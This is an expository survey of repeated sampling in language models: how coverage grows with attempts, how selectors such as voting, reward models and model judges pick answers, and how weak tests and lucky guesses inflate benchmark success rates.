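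Large Language Monkeys examined the reasoning behind 105 correct answers, all from Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, and found 96 of the chains of thought valid. Even on problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 of 15 were valid and only one was clearly wrong. The other three were for a problem with an incorrect answer key. Rare correct answers to easy word problems therefore mostly came from valid reasoning, but this small check doesn't show whether the same is true for MATH or for weaker models.

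To describe how coverage c grows with the number of samples k, they fitted the curve

c = exp(a k^b)

where a and b are constants, both negative when coverage climbs towards 1. This is the power law from the previous section with the signs written differently. For example, a curve through the two SWE-bench Lite figures in the table has a = −1.84 and b = −0.21. It predicts 27% coverage at five attempts, and the measured figure was 29.6%.

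The formula fits other results less well, with the largest mismatch on MiniF2F, where the curve for Llama 3 8B visibly departs from it. It can't describe the Pythia results on CodeContests at all, because coverage there was zero and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Even a good fit is weak evidence about larger numbers of samples, because the fit used points from the whole range and left none to test its predictions. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n samples per problem don't determine coverage beyond n, even with unlimited problems. Forecasts beyond n therefore depend on an assumption about how difficulty is distributed across problems.

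Models from the same family had coverage curves of similar shape, shifted along the logarithmic sample axis, so raising coverage from one given level to another took roughly the same multiple of samples for each model. Li and colleagues, however, found steeper curves for larger models. Both findings can hold if the full curve is S-shaped, because a weak model would still be on the flat lower part when a stronger one had reached the steep middle.

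### What the 56% means

Brown and colleagues counted an issue as solved if any of the 250 attempts passed the benchmark's grading tests. DeepSeek's model scored 56% by this measure, while the best published system of the time scored 43% with one patch per issue. The model could therefore write more of the fixes, but a user could not have obtained its score. Developers wrote the tests to go with the real fix, so nobody has them when a new bug is reported. A deployed system would have to choose one of the 250 patches without them, and a random choice would be right about 16% of the time. The tests for 34 issues also gave inconsistent results, although leaving those issues out produced a similar curve.

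On MATH, where no program can check a new answer, the same study tried three ways of choosing an answer: a majority vote, the highest score from a reward model (a model trained to rate responses), and a vote weighted by those scores. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the coverage of Llama 3 8B rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the accuracy of the selection method that improved most rose from 40.50% to 41.41%. Out of 128 problems, the extra 9,900 samples per problem produced a correct answer for about 20 more problems, but that method chose a correct answer for only about one more.

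The cost comparison also assumes a reliable test for each bug. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek's model solved 29.62% of SWE-bench Lite for a total of $10.80. One attempt per issue solved 24.00% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.70% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek's model was the better buy for someone who had such a test, but anyone else would have had to pay for a way to choose among its five patches and would have lost some of the correct ones.

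### Reasoning models and harder tasks

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), Balachandran, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft ran nine models, five of them early reasoning models, about five times on each of eight tasks. When a perfect verifier chose among the runs, every model improved on every task. Even o1 and DeepSeek R1 could therefore produce correct answers that they did not give consistently.

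The study also compared GPT-4o's best of five attempts with the average single attempt of the best reasoning model. GPT-4o came within 3.5 percentage points on GPQA and 5.5 on a test of spatial relationships. Balachandran and colleagues conclude that a strong verifier could bring conventional models close to reasoning models on such tasks. But both tests are multiple choice. GPQA has four options per question, so random guessing would find the right answer to 76% of the questions within five attempts, and the best reasoning models scored between 76% and 78%. The gap stayed wide on the two sets of mathematics problems and two search puzzles, where a model has to construct its answer. These four tasks are better evidence, and they suggest five attempts did not make up for weaker reasoning.

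With many more attempts, GPT-4o nearly matched o1 on easy instances of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. When the researchers called GPT-4o up to 256 times per instance, the share of 100 easy instances with at least one optimal route rose from 42% to 95%. A user could get this gain without an answer key, because a short program can pick out the shortest valid route, which is optimal if any of the attempts is. On 100 hard instances, extra calls brought no significant improvement. On the 2025 AIME, each doubling of the number of calls added about the same number of points to GPT-4o's coverage.

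Hariri and colleagues released a much larger record for newer open models, with 1,403,520 attempts in total and 80 per question from every model configuration. Across 20 configurations and 120 contest questions, median coverage rose from 56.49% with one sample to 82.08% with 80. The median share of questions a configuration answered correctly in all 80 attempts was only 15%.

They then tested Qwen3.6, with 35 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort, on 186 problems from more recent contests. Qwen3.6 was also the selector, scoring each solution without access to the answer key.

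| Model and effort | Coverage with 80 samples | Accuracy after selection | Selection gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 94.62% | 86.56% | 8.06 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low | 72.58% | 58.06% | 14.52 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium | 91.94% | 75.81% | 16.13 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high | 93.55% | 81.72% | 11.83 |

Going from medium to high effort raised coverage by three problems and the number of correct returned answers by eleven. Longer reasoning at this level may have made correct solutions easier to pick out, perhaps by making them more common, without enabling the model to solve many new problems. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

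Coverage grew more on SuperGPQA, a graduate-level multiple-choice benchmark from which Hariri and colleagues took 3,600 questions in 72 fields. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b averaged 45.03% per response and covered 81.94% of the questions in 80 attempts. Most questions offer about ten options, so random guessing would cover nearly all of the remaining 650 in 80 tries. The model must therefore have kept choosing wrong options on those questions, unless the answer key is wrong. More samples of the same kind would do little to correct such repeated errors.

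### Where extra attempts still help in 2026

Several 2026 evaluations include repeated attempts by current models. Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026), in *CausalDS*, asked agents to draw causal conclusions from data. *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (2026) covers quantum computing programs. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-SWE*, had agents repair software that they could also see running. *Blind Spots* (2026) and *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) both cover command-line tasks, the latter using scientific software.

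| Task | Model | Attempts | Success with one attempt | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal questions | GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 96.1% | 100% |
| Causal questions | GLM 5.3 | 3 | 72.8% | 82.4% |
| Quantum code | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 85% | 88% |
| Quantum code | GLM 4.7 Flash | 3 | 25% | 40% |
| Repairing games | GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 37.9% | 62.1% |
| Command line | GLM-5.2 | 32 | 72.8% | 92.0% |
| Command line | Tmax-9B | 32 | 55.1% | 84.0% |
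| Scientific software | Qwen3.8-Max | 3 | 22.8% | 27.9% |

GPT-6 Astra gains little from further attempts at the causal questions, while GLM 5.3 still improves with them. Astra led despite using only about 5,100 tokens per task, compared with about 236,000 for GLM 5.3. But repetition helps Astra a lot when it repairs games. It fixed 11 of the 29 games at the first attempt, 17 within two and 18 within three. How much another attempt helps thus depends on how hard the task is for the model. It helps a lot on tasks of moderate difficulty, and the newest models still have some of those.

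Repeated sampling can also help a small model outperform a larger one. With 32 attempts, the nine-billion-parameter Tmax-9B scored higher than a single attempt by GLM-5.2 on the benchmark in the table and nearly matched it on a harder one, at 61.8% against 62.3%. Like the 56% on SWE-bench Lite, Tmax-9B's scores rely on each task's own grader to find a successful attempt.

Repeated sampling barely helps with some failures. On the scientific software tasks, 20 of the 46 task families had no solved task after three attempts. The published counts imply that Qwen3.8-Max's second and third attempts succeeded only about half as often as its first, so conditions may have differed between runs and the 27.9% may be too low. *CurveShift* (2026) gives clearer evidence. Older models solved 3.8% of its hard problems per attempt and only 7.0% within ten attempts, while a simulation with independent attempts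 predicted 19.6%. Newer models solved 27.6% in one attempt, far more than the older models solved in ten.

The research group Epoch AI reported a similar plateau on FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). GPT-5's coverage over 32 runs grew more slowly than the logarithm of the number of runs and seemed to level off below 50%. Such a plateau is specific to the model tested. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 covered 38% of the benchmark's hardest tier in ten runs, one of which solved a problem that no model had solved before.

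Newer models may gain less from repeated attempts on average. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) let models submit answers repeatedly and found smaller gains for recent models on a broad expert-level exam and on command-line tasks, probably because they solved more at the first submission. On medical conversations, gains were slightly larger for recent models. This is limited evidence about independent samples, because each comparison included only six models and later submissions could build on earlier ones.

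The number of attempts can also change which model looks best. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), which scores plans for laboratory experiments, found GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 level with one attempt, but Kimi K3 clearly ahead when graders took the best of ten. *Bank-World* (2026) ran two models eight times on each of 25 banking tasks. A Gemini model completed 19 tasks at least once but none all eight times, while a Claude Opus model completed 17 at least once and six all eight times. A bank that can check and discard failed attempts might therefore prefer the Gemini model, but one that has to act on the first attempt would do better with Opus.

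## Experiments on picking one answer from many

When no test suite or proof checker can identify failed attempts for the user to discard, a system needs a selector, a rule for choosing which sample to return.

### How the selectors work

Majority voting can fail for agents, as it does for programs, because equivalent responses can look different. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) sampled several possible actions at each step for a web-browsing agent and carried out the most common one. On one benchmark, the success rate fell from 22.6% with one candidate per step to 15.1% with twenty, probably because differently worded versions of the same action split the vote.

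To train a reward model on final answers, developers generate many solutions to problems with known answers, label each solution right or wrong by its final answer, and train the model to predict the label. A faulty solution that reaches the right answer therefore counts as right. A system can use the model's scores for best-of-N or for a weighted vote, which returns the answer whose solutions have the highest total score.

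A model judge is a language model prompted to assess solutions. When the same model wrote the solutions, the method is called self-verification. The judge can mark solutions one at a time, but marks are coarse, so two solutions can get the same mark. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, report ties in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. To reduce ties, they average the possible marks, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If the judge gives 60% to a mark of 8 and 40% to a mark of 9, the score is 8.4.

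The judge can also compare two solutions and pick the better one. Judges tend to favour a particular position in the prompt, so *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) asks twice, with the order swapped, and picks at random if the verdicts disagree. Comparing every pair among ten samples this way takes 90 calls. *OpenDeepThink* (2026) compares each candidate with only four others and then fits a strength s to every candidate, using the Bradley–Terry model:

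probability that i beats j = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

A win over a strong opponent then counts for more than a win over a weak one.

Selecting the answer with the highest model confidence takes the least compute of any selection method. A simple version averages the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in each answer, which requires no extra model calls. However, a wrong solution can also have high confidence.

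The earlier remainder problem, which asks for the smallest number with two given remainders, shows how these rules can lead to different answers. The scores below are invented, and every sample with the same answer gets the same scores.

| Answer | Samples | Reward-model score | Total of those scores | Judge's mark out of 10 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.90 |
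| 17 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 12 (correct) | 2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 10 | 0.85 |
| 47 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 10 | 0.80 |

Majority vote returns 19, selecting by confidence returns 17, and best-of-ten with the reward model returns 47. The weighted vote returns 12, because its two good scores add up to more than 47's single, slightly higher score. A judge that marks solutions separately cannot choose between 12 and 47, because both leave the right remainders and get full marks. A judge that sees both solutions together can identify 12 as the smaller number.

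### Sample, Scrutinize and Scale

Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, tested large-scale self-verification with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model. The model wrote 200 candidate solutions to each question and checked each one up to 50 times. In each check it rewrote the solution as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, searched for errors, and judged the solution right or wrong. The method chose the candidate most often judged right, unless the top three were within five percentage points of one another and disagreed on the answer. In that case the model compared each pair 100 times, and the method chose the candidate that won the most pairings.

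| Benchmark (questions) | Single sample | Vote over 200 | Checks only | Checks and comparisons | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, second exam (15) | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 457 | 467 | 495 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 125 | 135 | 164 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 94 | 97 | 137 |

The full procedure correctly answered between 20% (MATH) and 57% (AIME) of the questions that voting got wrong even though at least one sample was correct. Voting over more samples would not have achieved this, since voting over 1,000 scored about the same as voting over 200. However, each figure comes from a single run, and the gain on AIME is only four questions.

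On MATH, checking solutions one at a time did slightly worse than voting, but adding comparisons between solutions made the method better than voting. The top three candidates averaged nearly 90% favourable verdicts, so the individual checks did little to separate them. Zhao and colleagues explain that models often overlook a mistake when they read a solution alone, but can judge it once they know where to look, and comparing two solutions shows them where the solutions diverge.

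On one AIME problem, checking the solutions identified the correct answer even though voting would have chosen a wrong one. Of the 200 solutions, 124 gave the answer 1 and only one gave the correct answer, 601. That solution passed 98% of its checks, compared with 76% for the best-scoring wrong answer and 36% for the most common answer.

The checks cost far more than the solutions. Each check used about 13,000 tokens, so 10,000 checks used 130 million, which cost roughly $650 per question at the prices of the time. Discarding weak candidates after ten checks reduced this to $200, and using the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash for the checks reduced it to $12. But with Flash as the checker, the system solved 456 of the MATH questions, fewer than voting, and 119 on LiveBench Math, one more than voting. It did better on AIME, solving 7 questions, and on LiveBench Reasoning, solving 84.

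### When a larger pool makes the choice worse

Zhao and colleagues also found that, on questions where at least one candidate was correct, their selector became more accurate as the pool grew. They attribute this to better-written correct solutions in larger pools. With a less reliable scorer, accuracy can fall as the pool grows.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of its samples, and a scorer gives every correct solution 0.8. It gives most wrong solutions less than that, but overrates one in a hundred of them at 0.9. Best-of-N then succeeds if the pool contains a correct solution and no overrated one, which has probability

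0.992^N − 0.792^N

The chance of picking a correct solution is 20% with one sample, 83% with ten and 86% with fifteen, but it falls to 45% with a hundred and less than 0.1% with a thousand. Overrated solutions make up the same average fraction of a pool whatever its size, but a larger pool is more likely to contain at least one, and one is enough to be picked over all the correct solutions.

A scorer that always ranks the better of two responses higher doesn't have this problem, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that such a scorer is optimal for best-of-N. Real scorers make mistakes, and picking the highest-scoring response favors those the scorer overrates. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton demonstrated this in 2022 by selecting responses with one reward model and judging the result with a second, held-out one, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large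 Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes. The two scores diverged for reward models of every size they tested, under both best-of-N and training. Because the second scorer was also a model, the experiment measured disagreement between scorers, not accuracy against known answers.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, later constructed a case in which best-of-N with a large N picks the worst of a group of responses, even though the scorer's average error is limited. A random choice from the group would be better. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) gives a more favourable result for a different measure, how often the chosen response beats a rival. Its bound still includes a term for the growing chance of picking a response on which the scorer is wrong.

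Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out when accuracy will rise and then fall. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong solutions follow bell curves with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. The highest of n scores from a bell curve is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n), so the mean matters most in a small pool and the spread matters most in a large one. If correct solutions have the higher mean but wrong ones have the wider spread, the best wrong score catches up at about

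n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

When the means are one unit apart, n* is about 260 if the standard deviations differ by 0.3 and about 7 if they differ by 0.5, so small errors in measuring the spread greatly change the predicted n*. The formula also leaves out the share of samples that are correct.

Yano and colleagues applied several reward models to the 10,000 samples per problem released by Brown and colleagues. Correct solutions scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong ones often varied more. Accuracy sometimes levelled off or fell while coverage kept rising.

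Researchers have proposed several remedies. Yano and colleagues fit two bell curves to the scores as they arrive, without knowing which solutions are correct, and stop sampling once the pool reaches the estimated n*. With the reward model most prone to overrating, this improved accuracy on the problems where best-of-N declined, but not on the others, and used fewer samples. They also describe HedgeTune, a 2025 method by Hadi Khalaf and colleagues that uses validation data to tune the selection for each dataset. Another option is to combine several reward models, but *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) points out that organisations typically train only one per domain.

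With a good scorer and a moderate number of samples, adding more samples can do little harm. In *Probabilistic Optimality for Inference-time Scaling*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a mathematics reward model to choose among samples from a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model. Going from 8 to 64 samples raised accuracy from 70% to 80% on AIME 2024 and from 43.3% to 53.3% on AIME 2025, while accuracy with voting stayed at 60% and 40%. On MATH-500, accuracy with the reward model fell from 94.8% to 94.0%, a loss of four questions.

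### How much of the gap verifiers close in 2026

The gap between coverage and single-attempt accuracy remains wide for some of the strongest models. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) reports gaps of 13.0 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 for Claude Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4, with coverage measured over five attempts.

The share of such a gap that a verifier can close depends heavily on the task. In *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, Hu (2026) drew five samples per problem from a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.6, on benchmarks that included LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. The table combines these results with those of Kwok and colleagues on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs. Its last column gives the share of the gap between single-sample accuracy and coverage that the verifier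 closed.

| Task | Verifier | Single sample | After selection | Coverage | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Public tests | 72.3% | 80.5% | 84.1% | 69% |
| LiveCodeBench | Model judge | 72.3% | 75.8% | 84.1% | 30% |
| LiveCodeBench | Tests written by a model | 72.3% | 75.0% | 84.1% | 23% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Model judge | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |
| GPQA Diamond | Model judge | 47.6% | 46.0% | 50.7% | None (accuracy fell) |

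Public tests come with the problem, so a contestant could use them too. Hu treats the result from public tests as an upper bound because some of these tests may overlap with the hidden tests that decide the grade. With tests written by a model, at least one candidate passed on only 36% of the problems, and the system kept the first sample on the rest. Using these tests, the system replaced a correct first sample with a wrong one only twice in about 2,900 trials. With the model judge, it did so 98 times but also replaced 199 wrong first samples with correct ones.

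The judge had little room to improve results on GPQA, since all five samples gave the same answer in 87.5% of the trials. It corrected five wrong answers but changed fifteen right ones to wrong ones. On hard MATH problems, it scored 3.2 points below voting, while counting algebraically equivalent answers as the same vote gained 4.7 points. By contrast, Gemini's self-verification succeeded on mathematics, likely because it checked each solution dozens of times and compared the leading ones.

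Comparing candidates also helps on real software. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eight patches for each issue in SWE-bench Lite and choose one without running any code. Taking the first patch resolved 26.3% of the issues, scoring each patch separately resolved 28.3%, and comparing them in pairs resolved 33.3%. On one contest problem in the paper, separate scoring gave 12 of 16 programs full marks, although only four were correct.

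A verifier can also run its own checks. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) split this work among several model calls, which list the task's requirements, devise checks, run them and review the evidence. They tested the verifier on five recorded runs for each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. At least one run had succeeded on 86 tasks. The new verifier chose a successful run on 80, compared with 74 for the scoring method of Kwok and colleagues using the same model, and about 78 for that method's best published version. Only 36 tasks had both successful and failed runs, and on these the scores were 30, 24 and about 28. The score of 30 may be too high, because a tie for first place counted as a correct choice if any of the tied runs had succeeded.

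An agent whose mistakes are hard to undo may be unable to try several candidates. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) has a model predict the result of each action, so that only the chosen run is carried out in the real environment. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, GPT-5.4 succeeded 52.3% of the time with one simulated run and 65.3% when choosing among sixteen.

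Trained verifiers do best where solutions are easy to check. In the puzzle Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, and a short program could check the solutions without error. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) used 32 samples per puzzle and considered only puzzles with both correct and wrong samples. Voting chose a wrong answer on 24.7% of these puzzles, compared with 3.1% for the trained verifier.

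More checking by a model judge eventually stops improving accuracy. Buvanesh and colleagues had two small models each choose from 128 of its own samples by repeatedly scoring them in random groups of four. Accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 percentage points below coverage. When Gemini 3.1 Pro chose among eight attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, accuracy levelled off about 9 points below coverage.

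To explain the plateau, take one correct and one wrong solution, and let q be the chance that the judge fails to score the correct one higher. The expected error splits into two parts:

q = q² + q(1 − q)

The first part is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Averaging more judgments generally pushes q towards 0 or 1, which removes the variance. But if the judge consistently prefers the wrong solution, q approaches 1 and the error remains. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that bias would account for 91% to 99% of the ranking error as computation grows. Voting has the same weakness when the most common answer is wrong. In a preliminary experiment, using other models as judges reduced the bias.

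### Counting the verifier's calls

Some compute comparisons leave out the verifier. Wang, Wang and colleagues list identical token counts for voting and best-of-N, although only best-of-N runs a second model over every sample. Singh and colleagues count every call. With 64 calls in total, a small Qwen3 model reached about 33% on programming benchmarks when answers were scored separately and 45% when they were compared in pairs.

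Comparing every pair among twenty candidates takes 190 comparisons. To save some of them, Kwok and colleagues first compare each candidate with two neighbours in a random ring, then compare the whole field with the k leaders, which takes

N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2

comparisons, or 74 for twenty candidates and three leaders. Buvanesh and colleagues save calls by scoring four candidates at once, so that one round over 128 candidates takes 32 calls. Measured in dollars, their method usually matched the best accuracy of its rivals for 17% to 42% less. On LiveCodeBench, though, all the methods they compared reached similar peaks.

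Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification* that a verifier can reject an answer once it fails one requirement, but must check every requirement before accepting it. Their method therefore spends more of the verification budget on answers that seem to take little work to confirm.

Confidence avoids these drawbacks, but its usefulness varies. Buvanesh and colleagues compared it with model judging as a way to drop weak solutions early. On AIME 2024, which the model already handled well, the two methods reached similar accuracy. On LiveCodeBench, judging was more accurate by at least ten percentage points.

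### Is recognising an answer a form of reasoning?

Gemini found the answer 601 only once in 200 attempts, yet approved it in 98% of its checks. One view is that this is better reasoning, because the model used no answer key or outside program and each check was itself a chain of thought that looked for errors. People also count checking as part of solving a problem, and a reasoning model that drops a bad approach halfway through is similarly checking its work within one response. There is some evidence that solving and checking are related skills. When Singh and colleagues trained a model to compare solutions as well as write them, its pass@1 on CodeContests was 8.7 points higher than after ordinary reinforcement learning.

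The opposing view is that the model became no better at solving the problem. Each new attempt still had about a 0.5% chance of success, and a selector can't return an answer that is not among the samples. At that rate, 200 samples would contain no correct solution 37% of the time. In those cases, the same checks would have favoured the wrong answer 6, which passed 76% of them.

Which view is right depends on whether the whole system or the model's individual attempts are being measured. The system reasoned better, because it used the model's own judgment to reject a popular wrong answer, but the individual attempts did not improve. When a test suite picks the answer, as the public tests do on LiveCodeBench, the first view loses its main support, because the ability to recognise a correct answer comes from outside the model.

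## Audits of the successes that benchmarks count

Some samples that count towards coverage are faulty programs that pass the tests. Others reach the correct numerical answer by luck or through invalid steps. Several research groups have rechecked accepted samples to see how many are sound.

### Programs that pass weak tests

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested models on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python tasks. Both have an ordinary test suite and a stricter, extended one. The researchers used the ordinary tests as the verifier and the extended tests to check whether accepted programs were correct. Most models wrote at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

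In one HumanEval task, a program must return the positive numbers in a list. A program written by the model CodeGen-6B found them but cut off everything after the decimal point. It passed the ordinary tests, which used only whole numbers, and failed the extended ones. Other accepted programs lost duplicate entries or ran too slowly on large inputs.

False positives like these limit what further attempts can achieve. Let a be the probability that a sample is correct and passes the tests, and w the probability that it is wrong and passes. The system samples until a program passes and then returns it. It returns a correct program on attempt i if the first i − 1 samples fail the tests and the next one is correct and passes, which has probability (1 − a − w)^(i−1) × a. Adding this up over N attempts gives

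chance of returning a correct program = a/(a + w) × [1 − (1 − a − w)^N]

As N grows, the bracket tends to 1, so the expression tends to a/(a + w), the chance that a passing program is correct. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that the same formula holds when the system draws all N samples first and then picks one at random from those that pass.

Suppose that 10% of samples are correct and pass, while another 5% are wrong and pass. The ceiling is then 0.10/0.15, or two thirds.

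| Attempts | At least one sample is correct | At least one sample passes | The returned program is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 55.6% | 37.1% |
| 20 | 87.8% | 96.1% | 64.1% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 66.7% |

A benchmark that grades with the same weak tests would show a 96% success rate after 20 attempts, although a user would get a correct program only 64% of the time. If the tests also rejected half the correct samples, a would fall to 5% and the ceiling to one half.

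Stroebl and colleagues found lower ceilings for weaker models, because a larger share of their passing programs were wrong. For some of these models, the ceiling was below GPT-4o's pass@1, so even unlimited attempts could not match a single sample from GPT-4o. Tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect and were common. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct.

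Iyengar's figures for HumanEval seem to show the opposite. Of GPT-4o's wrong programs, 31% passed the ordinary tests, compared with 1.5% of those by the much weaker Vicuna-7B. Iyengar presents this as a replication, but Stroebl and colleagues measured a different rate, the share of passing programs that are wrong, which also depends on how often the model is right. If Vicuna were right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 90%, about 12% of Vicuna's passing programs would be wrong and only 3% of GPT-4o's, because GPT-4o would write far fewer wrong programs, even though the tests would miss a larger share of them.

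### When a wrong program has a cost

The formula's value never falls as N grows, so extra attempts can't reduce the chance of returning a correct program. They can still do harm if a wrong program is worse than none. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a reward of 1, no program a reward of 0, and a wrong program a penalty of up to 8. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models compared. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero.

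Their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B shows why the best number of attempts is so low. It treats 58% of tasks as easy, with a success rate of 87%, and the rest as hard, with a success rate of 13%. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones, so 3% of samples on easy tasks are wrong but pass, compared with 22% on hard tasks. The first attempt settles most of the easy tasks, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong than right. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong program that passes, the second attempt adds 0.023 to the average reward and the third subtracts 0.011, so two attempts are best.

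The result depends on the penalty and the model. For the Code Llama models and Cohere's Command models, the false-positive rate rose slowly with the number of attempts, and many more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

Checking each sample more times raises the ceiling on accuracy only if the verifier's mistakes vary between checks. Iyengar examined eight model judges' verdicts on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems and found that at least six judges had accepted the same wrong answer in a third of cases. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of one changed final accuracy by −0.3 to +0.1 percentage points. On GPQA, where extra verdicts did filter out wrong answers, the gain was 1.2 to 4.8 points. Model-written tests can also share a mistake. *Verification Trap* (2026) covers programming prompts that contain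 a false premise. Increasing the number of model-written tests from 5 to 30 hardly changed how often the system picked a wrong program from 64 candidates on HumanEval+, and helped only modestly on MBPP.

### Repairs to real software

Weak tests also inflate scores on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to strengthen the benchmark's tests. The model first wrote tests for lines of code that the fix affected but the old tests never ran. It then wrote plausible but faulty fixes that passed the existing tests, and further tests to catch them. The 30 highest-ranked agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and 2,184 of these (19.78%) failed the new ones. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

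In one of these tasks, the software had to pass a database password to another program that accepts only text. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion to text. The original test used a password that was already text, so all 25 passed.

An earlier audit, *UTBoost* (2025), identified only 36 tasks with inadequate tests. Counting only those tasks, 28.4% of passing patches in SWE-bench Lite and 15.7% in SWE-bench Verified were wrong. Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so the number of false positives found depends heavily on how thorough the audit is. Their own figure could be somewhat too high, because the model was given the official fix while writing the tests, and some tests at first required details specific to that fix. They had the model loosen those tests, but a few overly strict ones may remain.

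The agents in this audit submitted one patch per issue, whereas repeated sampling gives a weak test many more chances to accept a wrong patch. If a model can never fix a bug but 1% of its patches pass the tests, 250 attempts will produce at least one false success 92% of the time. The 56% coverage that Brown and colleagues reported on SWE-bench Lite after 250 attempts is therefore probably more inflated than a single-attempt score would be.

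Some tests reject valid solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write tests to check one particular change, which can make the tests too strict for other correct solutions. Human review avoids this problem but applies a broader standard. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* describes a study in which four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 contributions by AI agents. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers would not accept about half of the patches that pass the tests. Maintainers can turn down working code for its quality, and the agents had no chance to revise their patches after feedback, so this figure is not a false-positive rate for the tests.

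### Answers that a guess could find

On a mathematics benchmark graded against an answer key, a lucky guess earns the same credit as an answer the model derived. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025) measured how much coverage is possible without reading the question. Their baseline ranks the answers in a benchmark's training set by frequency and submits the top k to every test problem. For MATH, the list begins 2, 1, 3, 6, 5, 4, 8, 0, 12, 10. They compared this baseline with up to 1,000 of the released samples per problem on the 128 MATH problems that Brown and colleagues had used.

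With 1,000 guesses, the list covered 73% of the problems, more than any of the eight Pythia models. The 57% coverage that Pythia-160M reached with 10,000 samples is therefore no evidence of hidden mathematical ability. Yona and colleagues also read ten correct answers from Pythia-12B, the best of the models that did worse than the list, and found that the reasoning was wrong in nine. In one of the nine, about two cyclists who set out towards each other, the model multiplied 2 by 5 for no reason, went from 10 = 4x to x = 5, and was marked correct. Ten responses are a small sample, but the difference from Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, where most of the reasoning was valid, is large.

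Llama 3 70B solves nearly half of these problems with a single sample, and many of the answers it can derive are also on the list, so the 73% does not mean that stronger models guessed most of their answers. A mixed strategy, which takes ten samples from the model and uses the list for all remaining attempts, gives a better idea of what the later samples contribute.

| Model | Attempts | Coverage, all from the model | Coverage, ten from the model and the rest from the list |
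|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100 | 83% | 83% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1,000 | 94% | 87% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100 | 93% | 90% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,000 | 97% | 91% |

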